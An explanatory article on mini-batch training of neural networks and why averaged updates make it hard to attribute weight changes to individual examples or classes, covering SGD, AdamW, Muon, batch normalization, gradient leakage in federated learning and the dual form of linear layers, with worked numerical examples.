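# Mini-batch training and the attribution of parameter updates to individual examples or classes

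## What is a mini-batch update, and why are models trained this way?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train the network, a program runs examples through it, such as labelled photographs or stretches of text, measures the error in the outputs, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. A long training run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. In almost all current practice, the program averages the corrections for a group of examples, called a mini-batch or simply a batch, and applies the average to the weights.

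Averaging over a mini-batch makes training fast, but the weights retain only the averaged result. An auditor can't determine from the weights which example, or which class of examples (such as all the photographs labelled "dog"), caused which part of a change. Finding out what a model learned from particular data therefore requires another method. Methods that try to do this by scoring training examples for their contribution to the model's behaviour are collectively called training data attribution.

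### One update, worked through

The loss is a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the target. Its gradient is a list with one entry per weight, each entry giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, so a small move against the gradient lowers the loss. The per-example gradient, g_i, is the gradient of the loss on example i alone, at the weights the model has at that step. The learning rate, η, scales the length of the move. With θ for all the weights together and B examples in the batch, the update is

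θ ← θ − (η/B) Σ g_i

where the sum runs over the batch. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, "stochastic" because each batch is a random draw from the data. (Some authors keep the name for the case B = 1; here it covers any batch size.) One full pass through the dataset is an epoch.

Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts w·x for an input x and has the loss ½(w·x − y)² for a target y. The gradient on one example is then (w·x − y)·x. Let w be 2, the learning rate 0.1, and the batch these four examples:

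| Example | Input x | Target y | Prediction | Gradient g_i | Share of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | −3 | +0.075 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | +2 | −0.050 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −2 | +0.050 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | −0.025 |

The gradients sum to −2 and average −0.5, so w moves from 2 to 2.05. The last column shows each example's share of that 0.05 change, −(η/B)·g_i. Two examples raised the weight and two lowered it. The computer stores only 2.05, and infinitely many other batches would have produced the same value.

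### Two sources of speed

The first reason is hardware. A graphics processor contains thousands of arithmetic units, but it must fetch the weights from memory before it can multiply by them. With one short example, the units are idle most of the time. With many examples, a single fetch serves them all, and extra examples add almost no time until the units are busy. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) put this practical threshold at several hundred tokens (words or fragments of words) per device in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*.

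When a batch is too large for one chip, developers split it across many chips, compute gradients on each chip's share, and add up the results. *The Impact of the Mini-batch Size on the Variance of Gradients* (Qian and Klabjan, 2020) cites a well-known example from 2017, in which Goyal and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-50 with batches of 8,192 images instead of 256. Training time fell from 29 hours to one, with the same accuracy.

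Deep learning libraries usually compute the average gradient of a batch without computing each example's gradient, as *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* (Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2020) points out. In a fully connected layer, for example, one matrix holds the layer's inputs for every example and another holds the gradients at its outputs. Multiplying these matrices sums over the examples, so it produces the gradient for the whole batch without storing a separate gradient for each example in memory.

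The second source is statistical. Training should follow the gradient averaged over all the data, which a batch only estimates. If one randomly drawn gradient has variance σ², the average of B independent draws has variance σ²/B, because it is the sum of B terms that each have variance σ²/B². *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gives the same rule for all the weights at once, with the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients in place of σ². Faghri and colleagues tracked the variance while training three image classifiers and found that doubling the batch size halved it throughout.

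Suppose the four examples in the table were the entire dataset. The true gradient is −0.5, but single-example gradients have a standard deviation of about 2.1 around it, and half of all single-example updates would move the weight the wrong way. The average of 100 random draws has a standard deviation of about 0.2 and nearly always has the correct sign. A less noisy estimate also makes larger steps safe, so large batches reach a given loss in fewer steps. This saves time because steps have to run one after another, while the work inside a step can run in parallel.

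### AdamW and batch normalization

Few large models train with the bare formula above. The rule that turns gradients into updates is the optimizer, and for language models the usual choice has long been AdamW. For every weight it keeps two running averages, one of past batch gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). In the form used by Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, with g for the averaged gradient of the current batch, a step is

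m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, ε prevents division by zero, and λ shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Weights whose recent gradients have been large take proportionally smaller steps. Because v combines gradients from all the examples in a batch with those from earlier batches, an AdamW step can't be divided among examples as neatly as the update in the table.

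A newer optimizer, Muon, has begun to replace AdamW, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026). It updates a whole matrix of weights at a time and evens out the update's strength across the matrix's directions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of production models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using Muon for most weights and AdamW for the rest, mainly the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), uses AdamW only for normalization weights and other small parameters such as biases.

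Batch normalization is a network layer, common in image models, that subtracts from each feature its mean over the current batch and divides the result by the feature's standard deviation over the same batch. The layer then rescales and shifts the result using two learned numbers. This steadies training, but it makes the output for one photograph depend on the others in the batch, which causes problems when the whole batch comes from one class. At test time, the layer instead uses averages stored during training.

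### When a larger batch stops helping

Once the estimate is close to the true gradient, further examples add computation and little else. McCandlish and colleagues derive how the benefit tails off. If a step with the exact gradient could lower the loss by at most ΔL_max, the best expected gain from a batch of size B is

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

where B_noise, the gradient noise scale, is in the simplest case the variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. For the four-example dataset that is 4.25/0.25, or 17. A batch of one achieves about 6 per cent of the possible gain per step and a batch of 17 achieves half. A batch of 170 reaches 91 per cent, which is less than twice the progress for ten times the work.

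A similar curve can be fitted to whole training runs. Let S be the number of steps needed to reach a target loss and E the number of examples processed, with S_min and E_min their smallest possible values. The curve is (S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. A run at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of examples, so it balances training time against computation.

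In the eight tasks McCandlish and colleagues tested, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within an order of magnitude. Its predictions are much less accurate for recent language models. The derivation assumes plain SGD, and the simple form also assumes a loss that curves equally in every direction. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, therefore measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They launched several branches from saved copies of a model partway through training, each with a different batch size and a learning rate adjusted to match, and trained each branch on 2 billion more tokens. They took the critical size to be the largest batch size that did as well as every smaller one, to within 0.01 in the loss.

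The critical batch size starts near zero, climbs quickly and levels off around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or roughly 17 million tokens. The curves for the models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights look much alike. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. The tolerance and the length of the branches were judgement calls, so the plateau is a rough figure, but the shape of the curves suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them as training proceeds. With batches growing from 1,024 to 4,096 documents, the smaller model reached a slightly lower loss than at a constant 1,024, in 43 per cent fewer steps. Using 4,096 from the start took 75 per cent fewer steps and ended with a loss only about 0.002 above that of the constant 1,024 run, so starting with too large a batch did little harm here.

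Dang and colleagues investigated why a higher learning rate cannot fully make up for having fewer steps. They raised the batch size sixteenfold partway through training, which opened a gap in loss with a run that kept the smaller batch. They then kept the small-batch updates in only 768 of about 85 million directions in weight space, choosing those where the loss curves most sharply. This removed between 35 and 59.5 per cent of the gap over the next stretch of training, while choosing 768 directions at random changed the gap by at most 3 per cent. The learning rate that suits most directions at the larger batch size is evidently wrong for a few sharply curved ones.

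### Batch sizes in current language models

More training data supports larger batches. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule measured by Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch size for a run on D tokens is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens. For a run on a trillion tokens, that is about 10 million tokens.

The largest runs go well beyond this. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the smaller model, Flash, was trained on 32 trillion tokens with a batch that grew to 75.5 million tokens and stayed there for most of the run. The larger model, Pro, was trained on 33 trillion tokens with batches of up to 94.4 million. For 32 trillion tokens, the rule of Zhang and colleagues gives a batch of about 51 million, which is the same order of magnitude as DeepSeek's choice, although nobody has checked the rule anywhere near that scale.

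Research runs use somewhat smaller batches. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes an increase from 8 million to 32 million tokens per batch after the first 200 billion tokens. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares an AdamW baseline at 25 million tokens per batch with a Muon run at twice that size, and reports that AdamW became unstable as batches grew while Muon kept improving. Part of the recent growth in batch size may therefore come from the change of optimizer. One developer and a few research groups don't represent the whole industry, but their figures show the scale at which attribution has to work. A batch of 75.5 million tokens holds about 18,400 sequences of 4,096 tokens, which are combined into a single weight update. The whole Flash run makes a little over 420,000 such updates.

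### The price of one example at a time

Training on one example at a time would make updates easier to attribute to individual examples, but practitioners long believed that language models would not train stably that way. Many instead used gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before taking a step, to imitate a batch too large for memory.

Marek and colleagues tested the belief with batches from 4,096 sequences down to a single one. On a model with 30 million weights, all four optimizers they tried reached their lowest loss at the smallest batch. They argue that earlier failures came from leaving AdamW's β₂ unchanged. At the common setting of 0.95, a gradient's weight in the running average v halves after about 13 steps. Those steps cover about 7,000 sequences at a batch size of 512 but only 13 at a batch size of one, far too few for a steady average.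 They propose keeping the half-life constant in tokens, which means raising β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9999 when the batch shrinks from 512 sequences to one.

They then trained a model with 1.3 billion weights. Plain SGD on one sequence at a time matched AdamW with batches of 512, and Adam (AdamW without the separate shrinking of weights) on one sequence at a time did better than both. The AdamW baseline used published default settings because tuning it would have taken too much compute, so Adam's win is weaker evidence than it seems. In a fairer test on a model with 124 million weights, where every optimizer had its learning rate tuned, Adam at batch size one matched AdamW at 512, and SGD did slightly worse.

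However, Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fits a formula to a large public collection of AdamW runs and finds a best batch size well above one. It grows roughly as D^0.57, where D is the amount of training data, so ten times the data calls for a batch nearly four times as large. Those runs include a search over learning rates for each batch size, but whether the same optimum would hold with the β₂ correction as well is an open question. I think the two results together support only the claim that, with careful settings, single-sequence updates can produce a model of similar quality at sizes up to about a billion weights.

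The main drawback of updating on one sequence at a time is that training takes longer. With one 4,096-token sequence per update, the Flash run would need about 7.8 billion updates, which would have to run one after another. At an assumed hundred updates a second, that would take two and a half years and leave most of a large cluster idle. Marek and colleagues themselves advise using the smallest batch that keeps the hardware busy. For frontier models on large clusters, that can mean many millions of tokens. On a single device, it can be as little as a few thousand, which one long document can fill. So a small model on one machine can train on close to one document per update with little slowdown, but a frontier model cannot.

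### An example's share and its effect

Even a run with one example per update would answer only part of the auditor's question. It would show each example's share of an update (the part of that weight change due to the example), but not its effect on the finished model, which is how the model would differ if the example had been left out of training.

In the four-example batch, an example's share of the update differs from the effect of removing it. Example 1 had a share of +0.075. Without it, the average over the remaining three moves w to about 1.967 instead of 2.05, a difference of 0.083. The next update then starts from a different value of w, which changes the gradient on example 2 from 2.2 to about 1.87, so removing one example has changed the share of another. Over the hundreds of thousands of updates that follow in a real run, the initial difference can grow, fade or turn into something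 else, and we can't tell which from any single update.

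## What does averaging hide, and from whom?

Many different batches can produce the same update. For example, in a model with two weights, a batch of two examples with gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2) has an average gradient of (1, 1). A batch with gradients (3, −1) and (−1, 3) has the same average, so it would produce the same update. Each example in the first batch moves only one weight, while the two examples in the second pull each weight in opposite directions. An auditor who has only the update can't tell which batch produced it.

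The ambiguity grows with batch size. For B examples and d weights, the per-example gradients contain B × d numbers, while their average contains only d. An auditor could choose any gradients for all but one example and still find a gradient for the last one that gives the right average.

### Cancellation

Averaging hides the parts of gradients that cancel out. If two examples have gradients (4, 1) and (−4, 1), the average is (0, 1), so the step changes only the second weight. Either example alone would have moved the first weight four times as far as the second. An auditor who compared the weights before and after the step could wrongly conclude that neither example had any bearing on the first weight.

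Cancellation happens on a large scale in real networks. Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, measured it in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, just after the weights were given random starting values. For several kernels (the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image), they report both the gradient of the whole batch and the sum of each image's contribution, ignoring sign. With batch normalization, this sum is 13 to 20 times the size of the batch gradient, so more than 90 per cent of the images' contributions cancel. Chance alone could account for much of this, because independent random contributions centred on zero would give a ratio of about 11 for their batches of 128 images.

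Examples can also oppose each other systematically. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023) tracks paired groups of unusual CIFAR-10 images while an image network trains with SGD on batches of 128. The loss on one group tends to rise when the loss on its partner falls, though not at every step. In such cases, an average close to zero hides a lasting conflict between identifiable examples.

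The amount of cancellation can differ between two runs of the same model on the same data. Bui, Yao and Wang (2026), in *GRAIN*, trained the language model RoBERTa-large twice on RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and changed only the random seed. They split each batch at random into two halves and counted the steps at which the two halves' gradients pointed in opposing directions and were small on average. These made up 12.4 per cent of steps in the run that reached 84.5 per cent accuracy, and 43.2 per cent in the run that ended at 52.7 per cent, which is close to chance.

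Bui and colleagues attribute the failure to cancellation, but two runs can't establish that. When a model is stuck where the true gradient is close to zero, noise dominates the gradients of both halves, and they oppose each other about half the time. The cancellation may therefore be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Either way, an auditor who saw small updates in the failed run could not infer that the individual examples had small gradients.

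### When one class's output dominates

Bjorck and colleagues found very little cancellation between images in networks without batch normalization. The absolute values of the images' contributions added up to only 1.0 to 1.3 times the magnitude of the batch gradient, so the contributions to a given weight mostly had the same sign.

The cause is in the network's output, which has one number for each of the ten classes. Before training, the network without batch normalization predicts the same class for nearly every image. This prediction is wrong for most images, and every image outside that class produces a gradient that lowers the class's output.

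To find out how much this affects earlier layers, the researchers backpropagated the gradient from one output at a time, setting the other nine to zero. In a kernel in layer 52, most of the gradient came from a single output, whose gradients were about ten times as large as those from any other. Results in other layers were similar.

"Class" here refers to an output of the network, not to the labels on the images, so this doesn't show that images of one class caused most of the update. If the dominant output is the one for ships, the large gradient comes mainly from photographs of the other nine classes, and the ship photographs contribute in the opposite direction, so an auditor would be wrong to credit the update to them.

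The result also comes from an unusual network at the start of training. Without batch normalization, the network needed a learning rate a thousand times lower and about 2,400 epochs instead of 165. Bjorck and colleagues suggest that it learns little from the data in its first updates, which mostly correct a bad starting point. With batch normalization, the gradients were spread over all ten outputs.

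### Three observers

What averaging hides depends on what else an observer has.

| What the observer has | What the observer can work out |
|---|---|
| The finished model | The combined result of all the updates |
| The weights before and after every step | Each update and, with plain SGD, each averaged gradient |
| The weights at every step and the batches | Every per-example gradient |

The finished weights of an open model equal the starting weights plus the sum of all the updates. Anyone who downloads the model gets the finished weights, but normally not the starting weights or the separate updates.

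With plain SGD, an observer who has every update can also recover each averaged gradient by dividing the change in the weights by −η. In the earlier one-weight example, this gives the average of −0.5 but not the four separate gradients.

AdamW can hide even the average gradient. At the first step, its two bias-corrected running averages equal g and g², where g is the batch-averaged gradient for a single parameter. Ignoring weight decay, the update is −η·g/(|g| + ε), which is almost exactly the learning rate η in size unless g is tiny. The first update therefore shows the sign of each averaged gradient but almost nothing about its size.

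Averaging keeps no record of each example's gradient, but it loses no information for an observer who also has the batches. That observer can recompute each gradient by running the example alone through the network with the weights from that step. For instance, w = 2 and the four input-target pairs are enough to rebuild the whole table of gradients and shares.

Recovering the record takes about as much computation as the original training, because the observer has to recompute every gradient. The observer must also repeat any random choices made during training, such as how the program cropped each photograph. Batch normalization complicates recovery further because it makes an image's gradient depend on the rest of the batch.

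### Updates that expose single examples

The middle position in the table is common in federated learning, a method for training a shared model on data that stay with their owners. Each participant computes a gradient on a batch of its own data and sends it to a central server, which averages the gradients it receives. The server has the weights and the gradients but does not receive the batches.

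An averaged gradient could contain enough numbers to determine the images in its batch, although the earlier count of unknowns might suggest otherwise. That count treated the gradients as arbitrary lists of numbers, but real gradients are computed from real inputs. A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about 307,000 pixel values, and many networks have more weights than that. Recovery is not guaranteed, because different batches can yield nearly identical gradients, which also makes it possible to forge training records.

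*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) shows that some batch gradients contain exact copies of individual inputs, up to a scaling factor. The paper studies networks whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that every unit receives the whole input. A ReLU unit, a common type, outputs zero for many inputs, and those inputs contribute nothing to the gradients of its weights. If only one image in a batch of 100 activates a unit, the average gradient for that unit's weights is that image's gradient divided by 100.

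With 100 CIFAR-10 images per batch and 1,000 units, an observer who only read the gradients could recover between 20 and 27 per cent of the images exactly, depending on how the researchers set the starting weights and how far training had progressed. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the proportion was about 5 per cent before training and 17 per cent after 30 epochs.

Larger batches give more protection. With film reviews, the recoverable proportion was 90 per cent for a batch of 20, 55 per cent for 50, 25 per cent for 100 and 13 per cent for 200.

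Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of participants' gradients, doesn't entirely hide individual training examples. *SRATTA* (Marchand, Loeb and colleagues, 2023) recovered some examples from these sums and worked out which came from the same participant. The setting favoured recovery, with between 2 and 50 participants, no repeated examples and a fully connected first layer. Accuracy declined with larger batches and more local updates between rounds.

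An observer who has the weights and recovers an image and its label can compute that image's gradient, and so its share of the update. An auditor can't rely on this, because which examples leak depends on which units they activate, and in the CIFAR-10 tests at least 73 per cent of the images stayed mixed with others. Averaging therefore protects privacy less well than it appears to, but it still hides most of what an audit would need.

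### A linear layer as a sum over its examples

If the batches are available, we can calculate exactly what each example added to a layer. Most of the weights in a network belong to linear layers, which multiply an input vector x by a matrix W to give an output y = Wx. Let δ be the gradient of an example's loss with respect to y. The weight in row i and column j multiplies input j and adds the result to output i, so its gradient is δ_i·x_j. The gradient of the whole matrix is the outer product δ ⊗ x, a table of every entry of δ times every entry of x.

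For an example in a batch of size B, define the error signal e = −(η/B)·δ. The example's share of the update is e ⊗ x, and the update is the sum of these shares over the batch. Adding up the updates over the whole of training gives

W = W₀ + Σ e_t ⊗ x_t

where W₀ is the starting matrix and t runs over every example in every batch. The number of terms is the batch size times the number of updates. Each term keeps the error signal and the input that the example had at its own step. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, call this the dual form of the layer, and trace the mathematics to work on simple classifiers in the 1960s.

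The formula also divides the layer's output among the training examples. For a new input q,

Wq = W₀q + Σ e_t (x_t · q)

so each training example adds its error signal, multiplied by the dot product of its input and the new one. The dot product is large when the two inputs are long and point in similar directions, and zero when they are at right angles.

Suppose a batch has two examples, with inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) and error signals (0.1, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.1). Their outer products are

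| | Row 1 of the matrix | Row 2 of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.1, 0.2 | −0.2, −0.4 |
| Example 2 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Update | 0.3, 0.3 | 0, −0.3 |

The first weight in row 2 doesn't move, because −0.2 and 0.2 cancel. For a new input (1, 0), the update changes the layer's output by (0.3, 0). The dual form splits this change into (0.1, −0.2) from the first example and (0.2, 0.2) from the second, so both examples affected the second output even though it didn't change.

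The finished matrix alone doesn't determine these pairs. The update in the table also equals (0.3, 0) ⊗ (1, 1) plus (0, −0.3) ⊗ (0, 1), which uses inputs that were never in the batch. Any matrix with 800 rows and 800 columns is a sum of at most 800 outer products, however many examples went into it. To find the pairs that training used, someone has to record them during the run or recompute them afterwards.

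*dattri-LLM* (2026), which presents a software library for training data attribution, gives similar sums for convolutional layers, embedding layers and several kinds of normalization layer. In these sums, an example contributes one outer product for each position, such as a patch of an image or a token of a text. In an embedding layer, which converts tokens to vectors, each token has its own row of weights. With plain SGD, and if no other layer shares these weights, a text changes only the rows of the tokens it contains. The row for a rare word therefore reflects a few texts, while the row for a common word mixes contributions from almost all texts.

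*Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that never adds up the pairs. It replaces the dot product with other measures of similarity, for which no fixed matrix can stand in for the stored pairs, so each layer keeps a separate entry for every training example and grows at every step. The design is meant to improve learning, and early results on image classification are promising. To limit the growth, the researchers also tested a hybrid that adds an entry only when an input differs enough from earlier ones and otherwise makes an ordinary weight update. The hybrid performed as well at a small fraction of the size, but the examples behind the ordinary updates no longer have their own entries.

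### The dual form of a digit classifier

Irie and colleagues tested how much the stored pairs explain about a trained network. They trained a network with three linear layers on MNIST, using plain SGD for 3,000 updates with a batch size of 128. Training produced 384,000 pairs per layer, and the network classified 97 per cent of the test images correctly.

For each test image, they computed the dot product of its input to a layer with every stored input to the same layer. They added up these scores for each digit and checked whether the digit with the highest total matched the network's answer. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the two matched and, for images the network got wrong, how often the digit with the highest total was the true label.

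| Layer | Correct answers: matches the answer | Wrong answers: matches the answer | Wrong answers: matches the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1 | 49.5 | 17.2 |
| Second | 78.8 | 52.9 | 18.0 |
| Third | 84.7 | 60.1 | 20.6 |

Random guessing among ten digits would match 10 per cent of the time, so the totals follow the network's behaviour, including many of its mistakes. The totals were more reliable than the top scores of individual images. For one picture of a 6, some training images of a 0 scored at least as high as the highest-scoring 6, but the 6s had the highest total.

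These percentages are weaker evidence about learning than they seem. The inputs to the first layer are the raw pixels, which training doesn't change, so an untrained network would give the same scores for that layer. The 75.1 per cent in the first row therefore measures how much images of the same digit look alike. Only the rise to 84.7 per cent in the third layer can come from what the network learned.

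The scores also leave out the error signals. An example's actual contribution is e_t (x_t · q), and the sign of each entry in e_t determines whether the example raised or lowered the corresponding output. Irie and colleagues tried multiplying the scores by the length of the error signal and found no consistent pattern, presumably because a length has no sign. A high score shows that a training example resembled the test image inside the network, but not whether it helped or hindered the answer.

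The class totals also don't require a record of each example. Adding up the dot products of many stored inputs with q gives the same result as adding up the inputs first and taking one dot product. In the second and third layers, ten running sums, one per digit, would therefore have given the same totals as the 384,000 stored inputs. In the first layer, the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, so the shortcut may not apply. Individual records are needed only to tell apart examples within a class.

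Later training can also mask earlier training. In a further experiment, the same network received 3,000 updates on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, after its 3,000 updates on digits. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97 to 45 per cent, although every pair from the first stage was still part of the sum. Leaving out the clothing pairs in every layer would restore the earlier weights and accuracy. In one case, the network labelled a clear 1 as a 3, which is the label for dresses in Fashion-MNIST. The stored pictures of dresses had the highest total in the last layer.

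The researchers also trained small language models. For a sentence about a warship, the three highest-scoring passages were all about warships, and a sentence about a singer with a similar structure was not among them. These are individual examples, and the paper gives no overall success rate for text.

Irie and colleagues list several limits of the method. It can't be applied to a model after training if nobody recorded the inputs. It identifies which training examples a layer combines but doesn't explain how the combination becomes a meaningful output. It also worked only with small datasets, because the inputs to one layer of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would fill about 14 petabytes. If a run is exactly repeatable, though, developers could train the model once, choose the test inputs they want to examine, and train it again, keeping only the highest scores and the totals.

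## When does an example have no separate share of an update?

The dual form gives each training example its own term in a layer's weights. This works with plain SGD and an ordinary loss because the loss is a sum with one term per example, each term depends on its example alone, and the update is linear in the gradient. Many training runs break at least one of these conditions, and an example's share then depends on how we define it.

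To write the condition as a formula, give each example a coefficient c_i, which is 1 if the example takes part in the step and 0 if it doesn't, much as Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) do in *MathaMAGICal*. The update is then

Δθ = −(η/B) · A · Σ c_i g_i

where A is a scaling that doesn't depend on the current batch. For plain SGD, A is 1. Changing c_i from 1 to 0 removes −(η/B)·A·g_i from the update, whichever other examples are present, and these amounts add up to the whole update. An example's term in the sum is therefore also the difference it makes when we leave it out.

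B must keep its original value when we leave an example out. Suppose two examples have gradients 3 and −1 on one weight, so their average is 1. If we average only the remaining example, the result is −1 without the first and 3 without the second. Subtracting these from the full average gives 2 and −2, which add up to 0 instead of 1, so even SGD would fail the test.

Momentum, which adds a fraction of earlier gradients to each step, is less of a problem for attribution. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) separates such a step into a fixed part from earlier batches and a part linear in the current gradient. Each example keeps its own share, but momentum spreads that share over many later updates.

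### Batch normalization

Batch normalization breaks the second condition, because an image's output depends on the mean and standard deviation of its batch. If a feature has the values 4 and 2 in a batch of two images, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, so the layer turns the 4 into +1. If the values are 4 and 6, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is still 1, so the layer turns the same 4 into −1.

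Suppose the layer multiplies the normalized value x̂ by a learned number γ, currently 1, and the first image has the loss ½(γx̂ − 3)². Its gradient for γ is (γx̂ − 3)·x̂, which is −2 in the first batch and +4 in the second, so the same image, at the same weights, raises γ in the first batch and lowers it in the second. If the image were alone in a batch, its normalized value would be 0, and so its gradient for γ would be 0.

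We can still compute the gradient of each image's loss within the actual batch, and these gradients add up to the batch gradient. But this divides the update by loss term rather than by image, because each image also affects the other images' losses.

Larger batches don't remove the problem. In a batch of 128, one image changes the batch mean only slightly, but that change affects the outputs for all 127 other images. Together, these small effects can be as large as the image's effect through its own loss term.

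The coupling between examples disappears if the normalization layer uses fixed statistics instead of the current batch's. For batches drawn from a single class, another fix is to add ghost samples, which are extra examples of all classes used only to compute the statistics. Most language models avoid the problem because their normalization layers compute statistics within a single token.

### Losses that compare examples

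Some losses don't split by example even in a network without batch normalization. Contrastive learning, for instance, trains a network to give similar outputs for two versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. A common loss for image i is

ℓ_i = −log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) )

where s_ii is the similarity between its two versions, s_ij is its similarity to image j, and the sum runs over the batch. If all similarities are 0, the loss is log 3 in a batch of three images, log 2 in a batch of two, and 0 for an image on its own. A single image has no gradient here because it has nothing to be compared with.

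Privacy researchers have the same difficulty, because differential privacy requires a limit on how much one example can change an update. According to *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (2026), this limit is hard to establish for contrastive losses, and several recent studies have switched to losses that split into a separate term for each example. One of these studies trained a vision model to reconstruct hidden parts of each image.

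The Cox loss, used to predict how long patients survive, has a term for each patient who died during the study:

ℓ_i = −h_i + log Σ_j exp(h_j)

Here h is the risk the network predicts, and the sum runs over all patients in the batch who were still under observation when patient i died. A patient who left the study alive has no term of their own but appears in the sums for patients who died earlier. If we credited each term to the patient who died, the patient who left alive would get a share of zero despite having changed the gradient.

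Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. To spread the work evenly, developers often add a load-balancing term to the loss. A common version is proportional to Σ_e f_e·P_e, where f_e is the fraction of the batch's tokens sent to expert e and P_e is the average probability that the model assigned to that expert. The fraction is a count with no useful gradient, so the term's gradient comes only through the probabilities. Each token's gradient from this term is therefore scaled by fractions that depend on every other token in the batch. If developers instead compute f_e and P_e within each sequence, the term becomes a sum of separate contributions from each sequence.

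### Adam's first step

Optimizers can break the third condition even when every example has its own loss term. Adam's first step divides the averaged gradient by its own size, so only the sign of the average matters.

Suppose two examples have gradients 3 and −1. The average is 1, which is positive, so the step is −η. Without the second example, the average is still positive and the step is still −η, so the second example's leave-one-out share is 0. Without the first, the average is negative and the step becomes +η, so the first example's share is −2η. The two shares add up to −2η, but the actual step is −η.

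The problem gets smaller after the first few steps, because the running average of squared gradients, v, then comes mostly from earlier batches. Suppose v is 1 for some weight, β₂ is 0.95 and the new averaged gradient is 3. The new v is 0.95 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.4, so Adam divides by its square root, about 1.18, instead of 1. The current batch still affects its own scaling, but much less than on the first step.

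This invalidates formulas derived for SGD. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, point out that such formulas model the removal of an example as a small shift in the weights. With AdamW, removing the example also changes v, which no shift in the weights can reproduce. So they model the removal as a change in the gradient and track its effects on the weights and both running averages.

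The Lion optimizer applies only the sign of a mixture of current and past gradients, so an example has no separate share of the update at any step. An example affects a weight's immediate step only if it flips the sign. In *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks*, Loverich (2026) uses a variant of Lion in networks trained without gradients, and notes that averaging before taking the sign generally gives different weight changes from processing the images one at a time.

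### Gradient clipping

To prevent sudden large updates, developers often shrink the batch gradient whenever its length exceeds a threshold. The update to each weight then depends on the gradients for all the weights. Suppose a network has two weights and the threshold is 1. After division by the batch size, one example contributes (3, 0) to the gradient and the other contributes (0, 4). The total is (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8).

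Without the second example, the gradient would be (3, 0), which clipping would reduce to (1, 0). The second example has no gradient on the first weight, but including it reduces that weight's movement from η to 0.6η. For the first weight, the leave-one-out shares are −0.6η for the first example and +0.4η for the second. These add up to −0.2η, but the actual change is −0.6η.

Clipping each example's gradient before averaging avoids this. *DP-DCAN* (2023) gives the standard rule from differentially private training, which divides each gradient g_i by max(1, ‖g_i‖/C) for a threshold C. The clipped gradient doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch, so the sum again splits into one term per example. Private training then adds random noise, which can't be attributed to any example.

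### Muon

We can write the gradient of a weight matrix as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ their strengths. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, which sets every strength to 1. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) shows that a gradient consisting of a single outer product u ⊗ v becomes (u/‖u‖) ⊗ (v/‖v‖). The update therefore does not depend on the size of the gradient, and neither does Adam's first step.

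With two examples, a weight can move although neither has any gradient on it. Consider the first step for a matrix with two rows and two columns, before any momentum has built up:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of example 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient of example 2 | 0, −3 | 0, 1 |
| Sum | 3, −3 | 0, 1 |
| Muon's direction | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |

The first weight in row 2 has a zero gradient from each example but moves by −0.6η. If we leave out either example, the weight doesn't move, so each example has a leave-one-out share of −0.6η. These shares add up to twice the actual change.

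### Choosing a convention

When the condition fails, an auditor can still divide an update, but only by adopting a convention. The table shows how five such conventions divide Adam's first step for two pairs of gradients. The actual step is −η for both pairs.

| Convention | Gradients 3 and −1 | Gradients 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | −2η, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Each example alone | −η, +η | −η, −η |
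| Derivative | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | −1.5η, +0.5η | −0.5η, −0.5η |
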